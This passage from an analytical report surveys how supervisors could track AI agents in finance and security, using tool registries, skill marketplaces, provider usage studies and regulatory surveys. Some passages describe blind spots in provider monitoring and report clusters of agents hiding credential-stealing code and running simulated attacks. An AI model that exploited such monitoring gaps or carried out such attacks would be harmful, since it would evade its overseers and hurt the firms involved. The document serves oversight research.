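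Many published servers do not work. Afsar randomly selected 400 servers from those in the official registry that users install from npm, and tried to start each one once. Only 48.8% started and responded. Another 13.3% needed login details, which is not a fault, since a payment server, for example, should require a login. The other 37.5% failed for other reasons. *A Measurement Study of Model Context Protocol Ecosystem* (2025), an earlier study of several MCP marketplaces, found that only 49.1% of 17,630 entries were valid. Stein's filters would have removed many bad entries, but Stein checked descriptions and did not try to start the servers.

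Stein reports that downloads of payment servers grew along with their number, so at least some of the new servers are probably being used. A supervisor can also separately count the servers published by registered companies such as PayPal and Stripe. These companies have to consider their reputations and support their customers, so their decision to publish a payment server is better evidence of expected demand than a hobbyist's. The supervisor could also run the most downloaded servers in a test environment, without real money, to see whether their payment tools work.

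Easier programming could eventually cause the public count of tools to level off or fall, even as agents gain more ways to act. If agents write their own tools whenever they need them, they have no reason to publish them. Stein acknowledges that the monitor would stop being useful in that case.

Tools that banks build for themselves already leave a similar gap. Stein therefore treats the results as a lower bound on what agents can do and recommends the method mainly for early scanning, followed by surveys, interviews and usage data.

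### Is finance an outlier?

Stein found that most action tools support medium-stakes occupations, but that finance has more action tools for high-stakes occupations than the overall pattern predicts. In a summary for the institute, Stein lists accountants and financial managers among these high-stakes occupations. If the finding is right, it is a reason to watch finance more closely than other fields.

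The evidence for it is thin. The prediction comes from a curve drawn through a chart that plots each occupation's stakes against its number of action tools. The curve has an R² of about 0.03, which means it explains about 3% of the variation between occupations. Many occupations will therefore lie far above or below the curve, so being far above it is not very informative.

The data behind the chart are also uncertain. Each tool's occupation depends on the one O\*NET task it is matched to, and two language models agreed less than 70% of the time at the detailed levels of this matching. A tool for checking invoices could easily be matched to accountants in one run and office clerks in another, which would change the stakes assigned to it.

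Many action tools exist for financial work, and this observation does not depend on the curve. For a supervisor, it and the list of payment servers are better reasons to look into finance than the claim that finance is an outlier.

### Security tools are hard to find in these data

Stein grouped servers by the similarity of their descriptions and found a "Security" cluster within IT. The study does not report the cluster's size, but IT as a whole contains 119,685 tools. Some security tools fall outside IT, such as ghidramcp, which connects agents to a program for reverse-engineering software and which Stein lists as an example of scientific research. The data include 141 servers for "protective service" occupations, but O\*NET uses that term for work such as policing and firefighting.

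Stein suggests that wide adoption of narrow tools for guessing passwords could give early warning of new criminal capabilities, but does not measure it. Attackers also don't always need such tools. Those in a 2025 espionage campaign that Stein mentions used general-purpose tools for running code, whose downloads look the same whether a programmer or a spy installs them.

A supervisor could fill part of this gap by grading security servers as Stein graded payment servers. One grade could cover servers that only read alerts, another servers that scan for weaknesses, and a third servers that change defences, for example by isolating a machine. Tools that guess passwords or break into systems would need a separate label, because security teams use them in authorised tests. The grading should cover the whole dataset, since a search limited to IT would miss ghidramcp. Stein offers the dataset on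 request, so the supervisor would not need to collect the data again.

### Skills and AGENTS.md files

When an agent uses a browser or runs code, observers can no longer tell from the tool what job it is doing. Stein proposes looking at the instructions that people publish for such agents. These include skills, which are reusable instructions for a particular job, sometimes with scripts attached, and AGENTS.md files, which contain instructions for agents working on a particular software project. A browser tool can be used to book travel or pay suppliers, but a skill called "pay invoices through the bank's website" would make the purpose clear.

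*Agent Skills* (Ling, Zhong and Huang, 2026) collected 40,285 skills from the marketplace skills.sh, recording each skill's name, location, date of first appearance and number of installations. These records could support the same kind of monitor as Stein's. They share the weakness that an installed skill may never be used, but the installation counts come from the marketplace itself, so a monitor would not need to match skills to a package site.

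Such a monitor could easily give a false alarm. For example, Skills.sh grew from 2,179 skills on 16 January 2026 to 40,285 on 5 February, with 8,857 appearing on a single day. The surge coincided with a wave of interest in OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program, and may consist partly of older skills that were new only to this marketplace. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) had already found 31,132 skills on two other marketplaces in December 2025.

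Duplicates can also distort the counts. In Ling and colleagues' data, 46.3% of skills share a name with at least one other skill. Some of these may be useful variants, but others are probably copies. Before reporting that skills for making payments have doubled, an analyst should remove copies, check several marketplaces and see whether skills of every kind doubled over the same period.

The existing categories do not help much with finance or cybersecurity. Ling and colleagues had a language model sort skills into 20 groups, and neither field has its own. A skill for following share prices might be under live data streams, and one for securing a network might be under infrastructure, which contains 24% of all skills. *Inside the Skill Market* (2026) mentions finance among the fields that earlier studies of skills covered, so relevant skills exist. To find them, an analyst would have to classify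 the skills' names and descriptions again.

Analysts also need to save old versions of skills, because a developer can add a payment step long after publishing a skill. *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026) points out that most research has treated skills as if they did not change. For skills on GitHub, analysts can use the public history of changes to find out when a payment step was added.

AGENTS.md files are likely to be less useful for finance. They belong to software projects, so they can show how agents help write a bank's open-source code but will rarely describe work in its accounts department. Stein already uses them as one sign that a new server was built with AI assistance. Banks can also keep their own skills and AGENTS.md files private, so Stein's remedy helps identify the tasks of general-purpose agents but does not reveal internal deployments.

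### What the AI Agent Index adds

Lists of tools and skills show what agents could do but not how much supervision a finished product provides. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documents 30 widely known products, including ChatGPT Agent, Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce. It records 45 items of information about each product, such as which models it can use, when it asks for approval and whether users can stop it.

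This information is useful once a supervisor knows which product a bank has bought. Staufer and colleagues found that ChatGPT Agent requires the user's approval for sensitive steps such as a checkout, whereas Perplexity's Comet browser proceeds on its own once the user starts it. HubSpot's business agents require approval by default, but agents that start automatically can work without it. If a bank used a product like HubSpot's for payments, the supervisor would know to ask whether anyone had changed the default and how each agent starts.

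The Index can also help interpret Stein's data. According to the AI Agent Index website, 12 of the 13 business products support MCP, so public MCP servers could be relevant to many firms. But Staufer and colleagues note that vendors often promote their own connectors instead. A firm that uses those connectors may give its agents many new abilities without downloading any public servers.

The Index has large gaps for anyone monitoring finance and cybersecurity. It covers only general-purpose products, so it leaves out agents built only for trading or handling security alerts. It also leaves out internal systems and does not record how many firms use each product or what they use it for. Staufer and colleagues relied mostly on public documents and did not test the products. They contacted every developer, but only four sent substantive comments.

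The researchers found no public information for 227 of 1,350 items overall and for 135 of 240 items about safety. They write "None found" when they could not find information and "None" only when they confirmed that something does not exist. A supervisor should keep the same distinction, because a product with no documented stop button may still have one.

The Index cannot yet show a trend. The first edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), covered 67 systems by Stein's count. The second edition used stricter criteria and covered 30 systems in more depth, so the drop does not mean that there were fewer agents. Only nine items stayed the same between the editions, according to the Index's *Further Details* page.

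Both sources are also going out of date. Stein's data end in February 2026, and the edition of the Index still on its website describes products as they were on 31 December 2025. A supervisor should check a product's current documentation before relying on an entry. For finance and security products that the Index leaves out, the supervisor could ask vendors for the same information, starting with what the agent can change, when it needs approval, how to stop it and what records it keeps.

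## Reading the usage data of model providers

Public lists of tools, skills and products cannot show what agents do once a firm has installed them. The companies that run the language models have much better evidence. For example, when a bank's payment agent runs on Anthropic's Claude, the bank's software sends Claude instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools it can use. Claude replies with a tool call, such as an order to pay a supplier £400, and the bank's software carries it out. Anthropic can record the order and whatever the bank's software reports back, but it cannot see the bank account.

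Usage records contain names, account details and business secrets, so a provider cannot simply hand them to a supervisor. Providers also worry that competitors could learn about their customers, and there are far too many records for people to read. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic addresses these problems by having language models read the records and showing analysts only descriptions of large groups of records.

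### How Clio works

Anthropic built Clio to study conversations with its chatbot, and Anthropic now calls it Anthropic Insights. A run has six steps:

1. A model reads each record and answers fixed questions about it, such as what task the user wants done, leaving out private details. For the payment agent, the answer might be "pay a supplier's invoice".
2. The system turns each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups answers whose numbers are close together. "Pay a supplier's invoice" and "settle a vendor's bill" should end up in the same group, or cluster.
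3. It drops clusters that contain too few records or too few accounts.
4. A model reads a sample from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. A model checks the summaries and removes any cluster whose summary still contains private information.
6. The system arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, so that an analyst can move from a broad heading such as "financial tasks" to a narrow one such as "paying invoices".

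Removing names in the first step would not be enough, because "reconcile payments for the only bank on the island" still identifies the customer. Tamkin and colleagues count information about a small organisation as private, so the later steps should catch such a description.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that analysing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. According to Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025), Anthropic used about a million conversations from a single week for its first study of AI use at work, and planned to repeat the study every six months.

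To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations on known topics. Clio put 94% of them in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. But it is easier to recognise that a conversation is about invoices than to judge whether anyone was supervising the agent. Anthropic's *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026) warns readers not to apply the published accuracy figures to questions about how the model behaved.

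The same document explains that clusters are bad for counting because two runs on the same data produce different clusters. A cluster of payment tasks could grow between two quarters without any change in use. Anthropic recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is, and clusters only to show what each category contains. A supervisor interested in payments could therefore ask a provider to classify every sampled call by whether it sends money to an outside party. The possible answers should include "cannot tell", because a model that has to choose between yes and no will choose even when the record contains no evidence either way.

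The wording of a question also affects how reliable the answer is. In 2026, Anthropic let three outside research groups put their own questions to its usage data. The groups first tried the questions on a public set of conversations, where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on the real data, and these errors were hard to catch because nobody could read the underlying conversations. A supervisor would need to test its questions on records that resemble a bank's, which the provider and a few willing banks could create together.

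### What happens to rare uses

Dropping small groups from the published data protects customers, but it also removes the cases that early monitoring is supposed to find. Suppose four banks have Claude agents that make payments without approval, and the provider only reports groups of at least ten customers. The group will not appear in the results, even if the agents send thousands of payments a day. If the number of banks rises to seven and then to ten, the published figures will be zero, zero and ten, so steady growth will look like a sudden jump.

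Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for identifying rare patterns, even very consequential ones. Anthropic also merges some clusters that are too small to publish. Merging keeps the records in the total, but a combined cluster of "invoice tasks" might hide the difference between agents that send payments and agents that only file the paperwork.

Stronger privacy protection will probably make this worse. Privacy researchers at Imperial College London spent two weeks trying to identify users from the results of the 2026 pilot and failed, although they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. In response, Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tests a local copy of Clio, finds that its layers of protection can fail together, and argues that such systems need formal privacy guarantees. These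 guarantees usually add random noise to the results, which distorts small counts the most.

Anthropic can see rare uses when it looks for misuse, because it then runs Clio without the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check, and a few authorised staff can trace the results to individual accounts. A supervisor could ask a provider to run a similar search for unapproved payments and report the number of customers only as a range, such as "one to nine". The provider might need a legal order or its customers' consent to do this, since a bank that lets an agent pay suppliers has not broken the provider's rules.

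### A million tool calls

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* is the most detailed study of agents' actions that a provider has published using this kind of data. Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' software requested in late 2025 and early 2026, and had Claude score each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means an error would have no consequences, and a 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent appears to be following explicit instructions, and a high score means it appears to be operating independently.

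Anthropic did not define the levels in between and relied on Claude's general judgement. This let Claude consider circumstances that nobody had foreseen, but Anthropic warns that the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging individual ones. For example, a supervisor who set a limit at "risk 5" would not know which actions it allowed.

About 80% of the calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. This is consistent with the figures for human involvement (73%) and irreversible actions (0.8%). However, all these averages mostly describe programming, the largest use in the sample.

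The irreversible share is also low because it is measured over individual actions. An agent that makes 124 checks before each irreversible payment has an irreversible share of 0.8%, even though all its work leads to those payments. The Stanford group in Anthropic's 2026 pilot counted whole conversations instead and found that in over half of them people delegated consequential work, which the group defined as work that affects others or is hard to undo. People were most likely to do this when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions. These were chatbot conversations, often about advice, so the result does not contradict the 0.8%.

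The 73% is probably too high as a measure of the supervision visible in the records. When Anthropic's researchers checked Claude's labels by hand, Claude was nearly always right when it found no person involved, but it sometimes found one where there was none. Many records contain text from people who are not directing the agent, such as a user whose message the agent is moderating. A fraud agent that reads a customer's complaint, or a security agent that reads a suspicious email, could easily cause the same mistake. Because these mistakes overcount human involvement, at least about 27% of calls had no visible human involvement. However, a bank employee might approve a payment later in a separate system that Anthropic cannot see, and the records would then understate supervision. Anthropic does not estimate the size of either error.

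Human involvement also fell as tasks became more complex. Humans were involved in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% for complex ones, such as finding unknown flaws in software. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that complex tasks may come from experienced users, who give agents more freedom. Part of the difference could also come from the labelling, because Claude judged both complexity and human involvement from the same record. A long record without human messages may look both complex and unsupervised.

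### The finance and security clusters

Anthropic published examples of the clusters with the highest average risk or autonomy. The table shows some of them in simpler words.

| Cluster | Autonomy | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals access keys in ordinary software features | 8.0 | 6.0 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 3.2 | 4.4 |
| Installing fixes on live web applications | 4.8 | 3.6 |
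| Simulated attacks to steal passwords and gain extra permissions | 8.3 | 3.3 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 7.7 | 2.2 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 7.6 | 1.7 |
| Checking that computer systems are working | 8.0 | 1.1 |

The two attack clusters are similar but have very different risk scores. Anthropic's label for the second includes "red team", the usual term for people who attack a system with its owner's permission. This may explain the lower score. Anthropic believes that many of the riskiest clusters come from tests of AI models, so they are weak evidence of real attacks.

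The labels may also overstate harm. Anthropic describes both attack clusters as "disguised as legitimate development", but according to its later guidance on Clio, the instructions for writing labels slightly favour clear descriptions of harm, and the labels sometimes reflect the worst interpretation. Tamkin and colleagues found a similar problem with Anthropic's safety classifiers, which had wrongly flagged several groups of harmless programming questions about security and networks.

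None of the published examples describes everyday defence, such as sorting alerts or isolating an infected laptop. Anthropic chose examples from the extremes, so the omission doesn't show that such work is rare. A supervisor who wants to know how security teams use agents would need a separate count of defensive actions.

Autonomous cryptocurrency trading has a surprisingly low risk score of 2.2, only half a point above sending meeting reminders and well below installing a software fix. This would be much too low for a live trade with a large sum, because cryptocurrency prices can fall quickly and an agent that trades continuously can repeat a mistake many times.

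Small or simulated trades are one possible explanation. A bad trade is also less final than a payment to the wrong person, because the owner still holds an asset and can sell it, perhaps at a loss. Or most calls in the cluster may have only looked up prices. If 80% of the calls were price checks with a risk of 1, and 20% were trades with a risk of 7, the average would be 2.2.

The score is therefore plausible as an average over tool calls, but a poor guide to how much a trading agent could lose. A supervisor should ask the provider to separate orders from price checks and report how many calls score above a given level. The supervisor would still need to get the account type and spending limit from the agent's owner or the exchange.

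### What experienced users change

Anthropic can measure how long its coding agent, Claude Code, works before it finishes, asks a question or gets interrupted. It calls this stretch of work a turn. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026. It fell somewhat from mid-January. Anthropic suggests that a quickly growing number of new users may have brought different work, and that people returned from holiday projects to more limited tasks at their jobs.

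A figure based on one turn in a thousand covers very little of the activity, but it is useful for early monitoring because new kinds of use often begin with a few ambitious users. The median had barely changed, so an observer who tracked only typical use would have missed the rise.

People also supervised Claude Code differently as they gained experience. Those with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any of its actions in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this to mean that experienced users had stopped checking every step and started watching for problems.

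The interpretation is plausible, but there are other explanations. Claude Code asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from users finding the setting they prefer. Experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. And people who complete 750 sessions within a few months are unusually keen and may have trusted the agent more from the beginning.

A fall in approvals at a bank therefore doesn't by itself show that supervision has weakened. A supervisor should also check how often staff stop an agent and how often the agent stops on its own. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. However, only 11% of its stops were to get approval before acting, and Anthropic acknowledges that it may not stop at the right moments. Interruption is also less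 useful for payments than for code, because a programmer can undo a bad edit, but a treasurer may not be able to recover money an agent has already sent.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) followed up with an analysis of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction led to about ten actions on average, and sometimes to more than a hundred. The average rose to about 16 actions when Claude made most of the planning decisions.

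The follow-up also found a shift towards work with more direct effects. The share of sessions spent operating software, which includes installing, configuring and monitoring it, rose from 14% to 21%. Some of this work changes live systems, as the work of a security team does. Claude could infer the user's occupation in about 70% of sessions, and "business and financial operations" was among the largest groups after computing jobs. This broad American category includes human resources specialists as well as accountants. A session in which an accountant writes a script to compare two spreadsheets would count towards the category, although no money moves.

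Anthropic left out sessions in which Claude Code runs without a person at the keyboard, and says they make up a substantial share of activity. A supervisor worried about unattended agents would most want to see these sessions.

### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes from the February study that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models can handle more autonomy than people give them. One piece of evidence is that the longest turns grew steadily instead of jumping whenever a new model came out. Another is that, between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks of Anthropic's own staff doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

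Anthropic compares its figures with tests by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. The 99.9th percentile of turn length in Claude Code was about 42 minutes. Anthropic rightly warns that the two numbers are not directly comparable.

METR's five hours is the time a person would need, while the 42 minutes is the time Claude worked. If Claude works ten times as fast as a person, it does seven hours of human work in 42 minutes, and the apparent gap disappears. METR's tests also involve no human interaction and no real consequences, whereas in practice Claude pauses to ask questions and people interrupt it.

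A success rate of 50% is also far too low for many jobs. No bank would let an agent make payments if half of them went wrong. A gap between test results and actual use may therefore reflect sensible caution rather than unused ability. Software is relatively easy to test, and Anthropic suggests that trust may develop more slowly in fields such as finance, where output is harder to check.

OpenAI has published figures in a unit closer to METR's. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift to Agentic AI*, estimated how long an experienced person would need for the tasks users gave to Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other office work. In the first half of 2026, the share of individual Codex users who submitted at least one task of more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. This figure measures what users asked for, and Codex may have failed at some of those tasks. A better test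 of the overhang would compare the estimated human time for completed tasks with the model's success rate on test tasks that would take a person equally long.

Some overhang is likely, but its size is unknown. Even a small one matters to a supervisor because firms could then increase agents' autonomy by changing their settings, without a new model. The supervisor should therefore check approval rules at regular intervals as well as after model releases.

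### Finance and security on other platforms

*The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents* (Yang, Yonack and colleagues, 2025) uses data from Perplexity, an AI search company, to study the agent in the company's Comet web browser. The data covers hundreds of millions of user interactions between July and October 2025. People in finance were among the largest occupational groups, after those in digital technology and academia. These groups are based on users' jobs rather than what they asked the agent to do, so a banker who uses Comet to book a holiday counts towards finance.

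Yang and colleagues also sorted a sample of requests by task. One category, "Investments & Banking", includes buying and selling shares as well as looking up financial information. It is not on their list of categories with more than 5% of requests. Personal use accounted for 55% of all requests. The data show that people brought financial tasks to a browser agent, but they don't show that banks were using it.

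The category would also miss most payments, because purchases of goods belong under shopping and hotel bookings under travel. Shopping for goods made up 9% of requests, although this includes searches and price comparisons as well as purchases. A supervisor interested in agents that spend money would need to add up the purchase and booking tasks from several categories. Cybersecurity is even harder to find, because it has no task category of its own and the occupational groups include it in digital technology.

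OpenAI's figures show fast growth but are similarly vague about finance and cybersecurity. Johnston and colleagues report that the number of weekly Codex users increased more than fivefold between January and June 2026. Among people who used OpenAI's products through an organisation's account, 17.3% had used Codex in the previous 28 days, compared with fewer than 1% of individual users. Growth was fastest among people other than software developers.

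Johnston and colleagues sort users into developers, general knowledge workers and personal users. A bank's accountant would probably be grouped with lawyers and sales staff as a general knowledge worker, and a security engineer might be a developer. People who manage their own money are among the personal users. An analyst studying finance or security would have to reclassify the requests by task.

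The study also shows the risk of treating one product as "the agent" and another as "the chatbot". In one week of June 2026, 60.3% of turns in Codex and 21.9% of turns in ChatGPT used at least one tool. Many of the ChatGPT tool calls may have been simple web searches, but ChatGPT has far more users, so its tool calls could outnumber those in Codex. A count of Codex users would miss all the tool calls in ChatGPT.

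OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to models from many companies, could in principle give a wider view of usage than any single model provider. But Stein notes that half of OpenRouter's usage is in the United States and that there is little evidence from Chinese or other non-American platforms. Yang and colleagues describe the main study of OpenRouter's data as a study of chatbot use, so its results should not be treated as figures on agents.

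### Who is missing from the records

Each provider sees only the agents that use its models. A firm may use one company's model to read invoices and another's to make payments, so neither provider sees the whole process. A provider's figures can also change when customers switch to a competitor. If three banks moved their payment agents from Claude to an OpenAI model, Anthropic would record a decline even though the total number of agents stayed the same.

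Related actions can be hard to connect even within one provider's data. Anthropic can read the conversation that leads up to each tool call, but if an agent starts a new conversation for every invoice, its small payments will look unrelated. Their combined value, which matters most to the bank, does not appear in the results.

Banks may be especially likely to be missing from providers' usage data. In 2024, Tamkin and colleagues excluded business customers from their published results, and even Anthropic's internal safety analyses left out certain organisations whose data it had agreed not to keep. A bank with strict confidentiality rules might well want such an agreement. Banks can also reach Claude through cloud companies such as Amazon, and the traffic that Anthropic samples may not include their requests. Before using a provider's figure for finance, a supervisor should ask which contracts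 and access routes it covers.

The studies of Claude, Codex and Comet all have authors who work for the company that makes the product. These companies choose what to measure and publish, and they benefit if agents appear both popular and safe, though this doesn't make their figures wrong. Anthropic's 2026 pilot partly addresses this by letting outside groups choose their own questions and publish unwelcome findings, although Anthropic could review their work for privacy, confidential information, accuracy and details that might help people misuse Claude. But each group received results from only about 250,000 conversations, all from consumer accounts. An independent study of agents in banks would need access to business customers' data.

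Model providers cannot supply usage data for open-weight models that organizations run themselves. Developers publish these models, so a bank can run one on its own computers without sending requests to an outside company. The records of what the agent did then exist only at the bank.

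## Asking financial firms and using supervisory data

Banks know things about their agents that public lists and providers' records don't show, such as whether a trial has turned into routine use. Outsiders have to ask for this information, but supervisors can often require banks to answer. Supervisors also already receive reports on banks' suppliers and failures, and these reports may mention agents.

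### Five ways to get the information

In early 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB) asked its member authorities how they track the spread of AI in finance. The FSB's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on 28 replies from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected some data on adoption, usually through surveys. Fewer than half did so every year, and none did so more often. A bank could take a payment agent from first trial to routine use between two surveys.

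The table compares the main instruments, including some that authorities did not design with AI in mind.

| Instrument | Who answers | How often | What it can reveal about agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary survey | Firms that choose to, often through a senior manager | Irregularly, or once a year | How common agents are among the firms that answer, and what those firms plan |
| Mandatory return | Every firm the authority selects | On the authority's schedule, often ad hoc so far | Totals for the whole group, including firms with no agents |
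| Inventory of models or agents | The firm's risk or technology staff | The firm updates it; the authority asks for a copy | Each agent's stage, tools, limits and approval rules |
| Outsourcing register | The firm's purchasing or risk staff | The firm updates it when contracts change | Which suppliers many firms depend on |
| Incident report | The firm where something went wrong | After each serious incident | How an agent's action led to harm |

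Voluntary surveys are cheap to run but attract firms that have something to report. The FSB reports that one authority nevertheless got a very high response rate, which the authority credited to simple questions and a form that firms with little to report could finish quickly. Without answers from those firms, a survey cannot show what share of firms has no agents.

A mandatory return, such as the questions American regulators were putting to banks in October 2026, prevents firms from opting out, but they can still interpret the questions differently. A bank asked whether it "uses agentic AI" can honestly say yes because of a chatbot trial or no because a person signs off every payment. Compulsion may also make firms more guarded, especially if they expect an inspection to follow.

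Many banks already keep an inventory of the statistical models they use, for example to score loans, but these inventories are poorly suited to agents. A bank may leave out a language model that it rents from another company, or record the model once even if fifty agents run on it. Authorities told the FSB about a similar confusion over models that firms buy and then modify, which some firms call third-party and others call internally developed. An inventory with one entry per agent avoids the omissions and undercounting, but few supervisors can assume that every bank has one.

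An outsourcing register lists contracts, so it is better for finding shared dependence on suppliers than for counting agents. A bank's entry for a cloud company might cover both file storage and the language model behind its payment agent. If the agent came with a piece of accounting software, the register may name the software company but not the model's developer. To find shared dependence on models, the supervisor would have to ask which model each supplier's product runs on. The answers would probably overlap a great deal. In the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance survey, 76% of financial firms used OpenAI's models and 57% used Google's, so many evidently used both.

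### What the Cambridge survey measured

This survey, the source of the 52% figure for agentic AI in finance, ran as a web questionnaire between October 2025 and January 2026. The researchers distributed it through partner organisations, direct contact and LinkedIn, and firms chose whether to take part. Of the 352 firms that did, 58% were in emerging or developing economies. About 37% had no more than 50 employees, and only 19 firms had more than 50,000.

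The survey counts a firm as an active adopter from the pilot stage on. The 52% figure combines the 29% (about 100 firms) that were piloting agentic AI and the 23% (82 firms) that had reached one of two later stages, "scaling" or "transforming".

Much of the reported difference between fintechs and traditional institutions comes from pilots. The overall figures are 57% for fintechs and 45% for traditional institutions, but for the two stages after pilots they are 25% and 23%. A supervisor who read only the overall figures might focus on fintechs and miss that traditional institutions had moved beyond pilots almost as often.

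Counting pilots also affects this figure more than the mix of firms does. In a country where nine in ten firms are traditional institutions, the survey's rates would give 46% instead of 52%. Leaving out pilots would lower the figure to 23%.

Reweighting cannot correct for firms that ignored the survey because they had no interest in AI. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 firms use agents, and that 60% of those firms reply but only 24% of the others do. The replies would then come from 180 users and 168 non-users, giving an adoption rate of 52% when the true rate is 30%. The Cambridge researchers acknowledge that firms engaged with AI may have been more likely to respond. They also say that smaller institutions make up a relatively high share of the sample. This could lower the result, since 47% of the smaller firms were adopting agentic AI, compared with 57% of the larger ones. A supervisor of large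 banks therefore cannot easily tell whether 52% is too high or too low.

The survey would not separate agents that only read from agents that act, even with a perfect sample. It describes agentic AI as systems that use tools and pursue objectives through autonomous, multi-step sequences of actions, so a bank could reach the "scaling" stage by rolling out a read-only agent to every branch.

### How many authorities are collecting data

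The Cambridge researchers also questioned financial authorities. Of the about 120 that answered on data collection, 24% collected data on AI adoption in the industry, 34% planned to start within two years, and 43% had no plans to. Fewer collected data on specific risks, with 18% covering dependence on outside AI suppliers, 13% covering AI-related cyber risks, and 5% covering AI-driven market correlations. In their own work, 28% of authorities said they were at least piloting agentic AI.

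The 24% seems to conflict with the FSB's finding that a large majority of its respondents collect data on adoption, but the surveys covered different groups. The FSB heard from 28 respondents among its members, while about 61% of the authorities in the Cambridge sample were in emerging or developing economies, where budgets and technical staff are often more limited. The FSB also counted research using public information as data collection, whereas some authorities in the Cambridge survey may have counted only data they get from firms. The FSB asked first, so an increase in data collection over time would not explain the gap.

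Both surveys asked about AI in general. An authority can collect data on AI without asking about agents, so probably far fewer than 24% of the authorities in the Cambridge survey could say how many agents their banks have.

### Why other surveys give different figures

Pan and colleagues surveyed 306 practitioners and conducted 20 interviews to learn how people build and run agents. A survey of people who work on agents leaves out banks that have none, so it cannot show what share of banks use agents.

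The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates the conduct of British financial firms, run a joint survey of many types of institution. The edition that the FSB cites covered AI as a whole and appeared in November 2024, the same month as MCP. Its figures for AI use mostly describe older kinds of system, so they should not be used as a British baseline for agents.

Companies that sell technology also publish surveys, and their figures vary even more. The Cambridge study cites one by the chipmaker Nvidia in which 42% of financial institutions were using or assessing agentic AI and 21% had agents in production. The 21% is close to Cambridge's 23% for the later stages. The 42% is ten points below Cambridge's 52%, although it should be higher because assessing is a lower bar than piloting. The two surveys must therefore also differ in whom they reached or in what respondents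 took "agentic" to mean. PYMNTS reports that 95% of large financial firms have widely deployed or embedded "newer AI tools" in their data and technology processes. This could be mistaken for a figure about agents, but the tools may include any recent AI software.

The Financial Stability Board has not settled on a definition of agentic AI. In October 2025, it described agentic AI as a "less formalised concept" for systems that perform complex tasks over long periods, often with limited human oversight. Its June 2026 consultation describes agents that plan, reason and execute complex goals "independently". The second wording could exclude agents that wait for approval, so a bank that applied each definition in turn might report fewer agents in 2026 even if it had not switched any off.

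### The FSB's indicators

The FSB separates direct indicators of AI adoption from proxies. The direct indicators include inventories of AI uses, broken down by financial activity, importance to the firm and type of AI, with agentic AI as one type. The proxies include patent applications, job advertisements and technology spending.

Two of the FSB's examples show how proxies can mislead. Among the largest American banks, AI's share of patent applications grew for most of a decade and then levelled off over the three years before the report. In a US Census Bureau survey published every two weeks, lenders' use of AI rose sharply in 2025. The two series cover different groups of firms, so they don't contradict each other. But a bank that buys an agent from a supplier has no reason to file a patent, so someone who followed only the patents might have concluded that interest had stalled.

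The FSB also proposes indicators for particular vulnerabilities. It describes the indicators for market correlation as proxies, because no direct measures are available yet. It does not label each of the others, so the table's labels for those are this report's judgement. The last column adds what a supervisor would need to know to apply the indicators to AI agents.

| Vulnerability | Examples of the FSB's indicators | Type | What to ask about agents |
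|---|---|---|---|
| Third-party dependence | Share of AI applications that come from outside suppliers; number of critical AI services that depend on one supplier | Direct | Which model each agent runs on, and whether the firm has tested a replacement |
| | Cost and performance of competing AI services | Proxy | Whether the agent's tools work with another model |
| Market correlation | Number of firms using the same pre-trained model; statistical links between AI use and price movements; autonomy of AI in key markets | Proxy | Which agents can place orders without approval |
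| Cyber | AI-related attacks on financial firms; internal AI incidents; incidents at AI suppliers | Direct | Whether an agent carried out an action in the incident, and on whose behalf |
| | AI uses in cyber defence | Proxy | Which agents can isolate machines or change settings |
| Model risk | Share of AI among all the firm's models; trends in supervisors' findings | Proxy | How many agents run on each listed model |
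| | Extent of automated decision-making | Direct | How many actions go ahead before a person has seen them |

Market correlation is the hardest of these to observe. If many banks' agents sell the same bond on the same morning, the cause could be a shared model or bad news about the issuer. One way to separate the two is to study what happens when a model suddenly becomes unavailable. The FSB points to a working paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao, who found that ChatGPT outages were associated with changes in trading volume, the variance of returns and the gap between buying and selling prices. They studied generative AI in general, and much of the effect could come from people who use a chatbot to read the news. A supervisor could repeat the analysis for a model that many trading agents use if it knew which firms use it, and an outsourcing register that names models would help identify them.

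### What gets in the authorities' way

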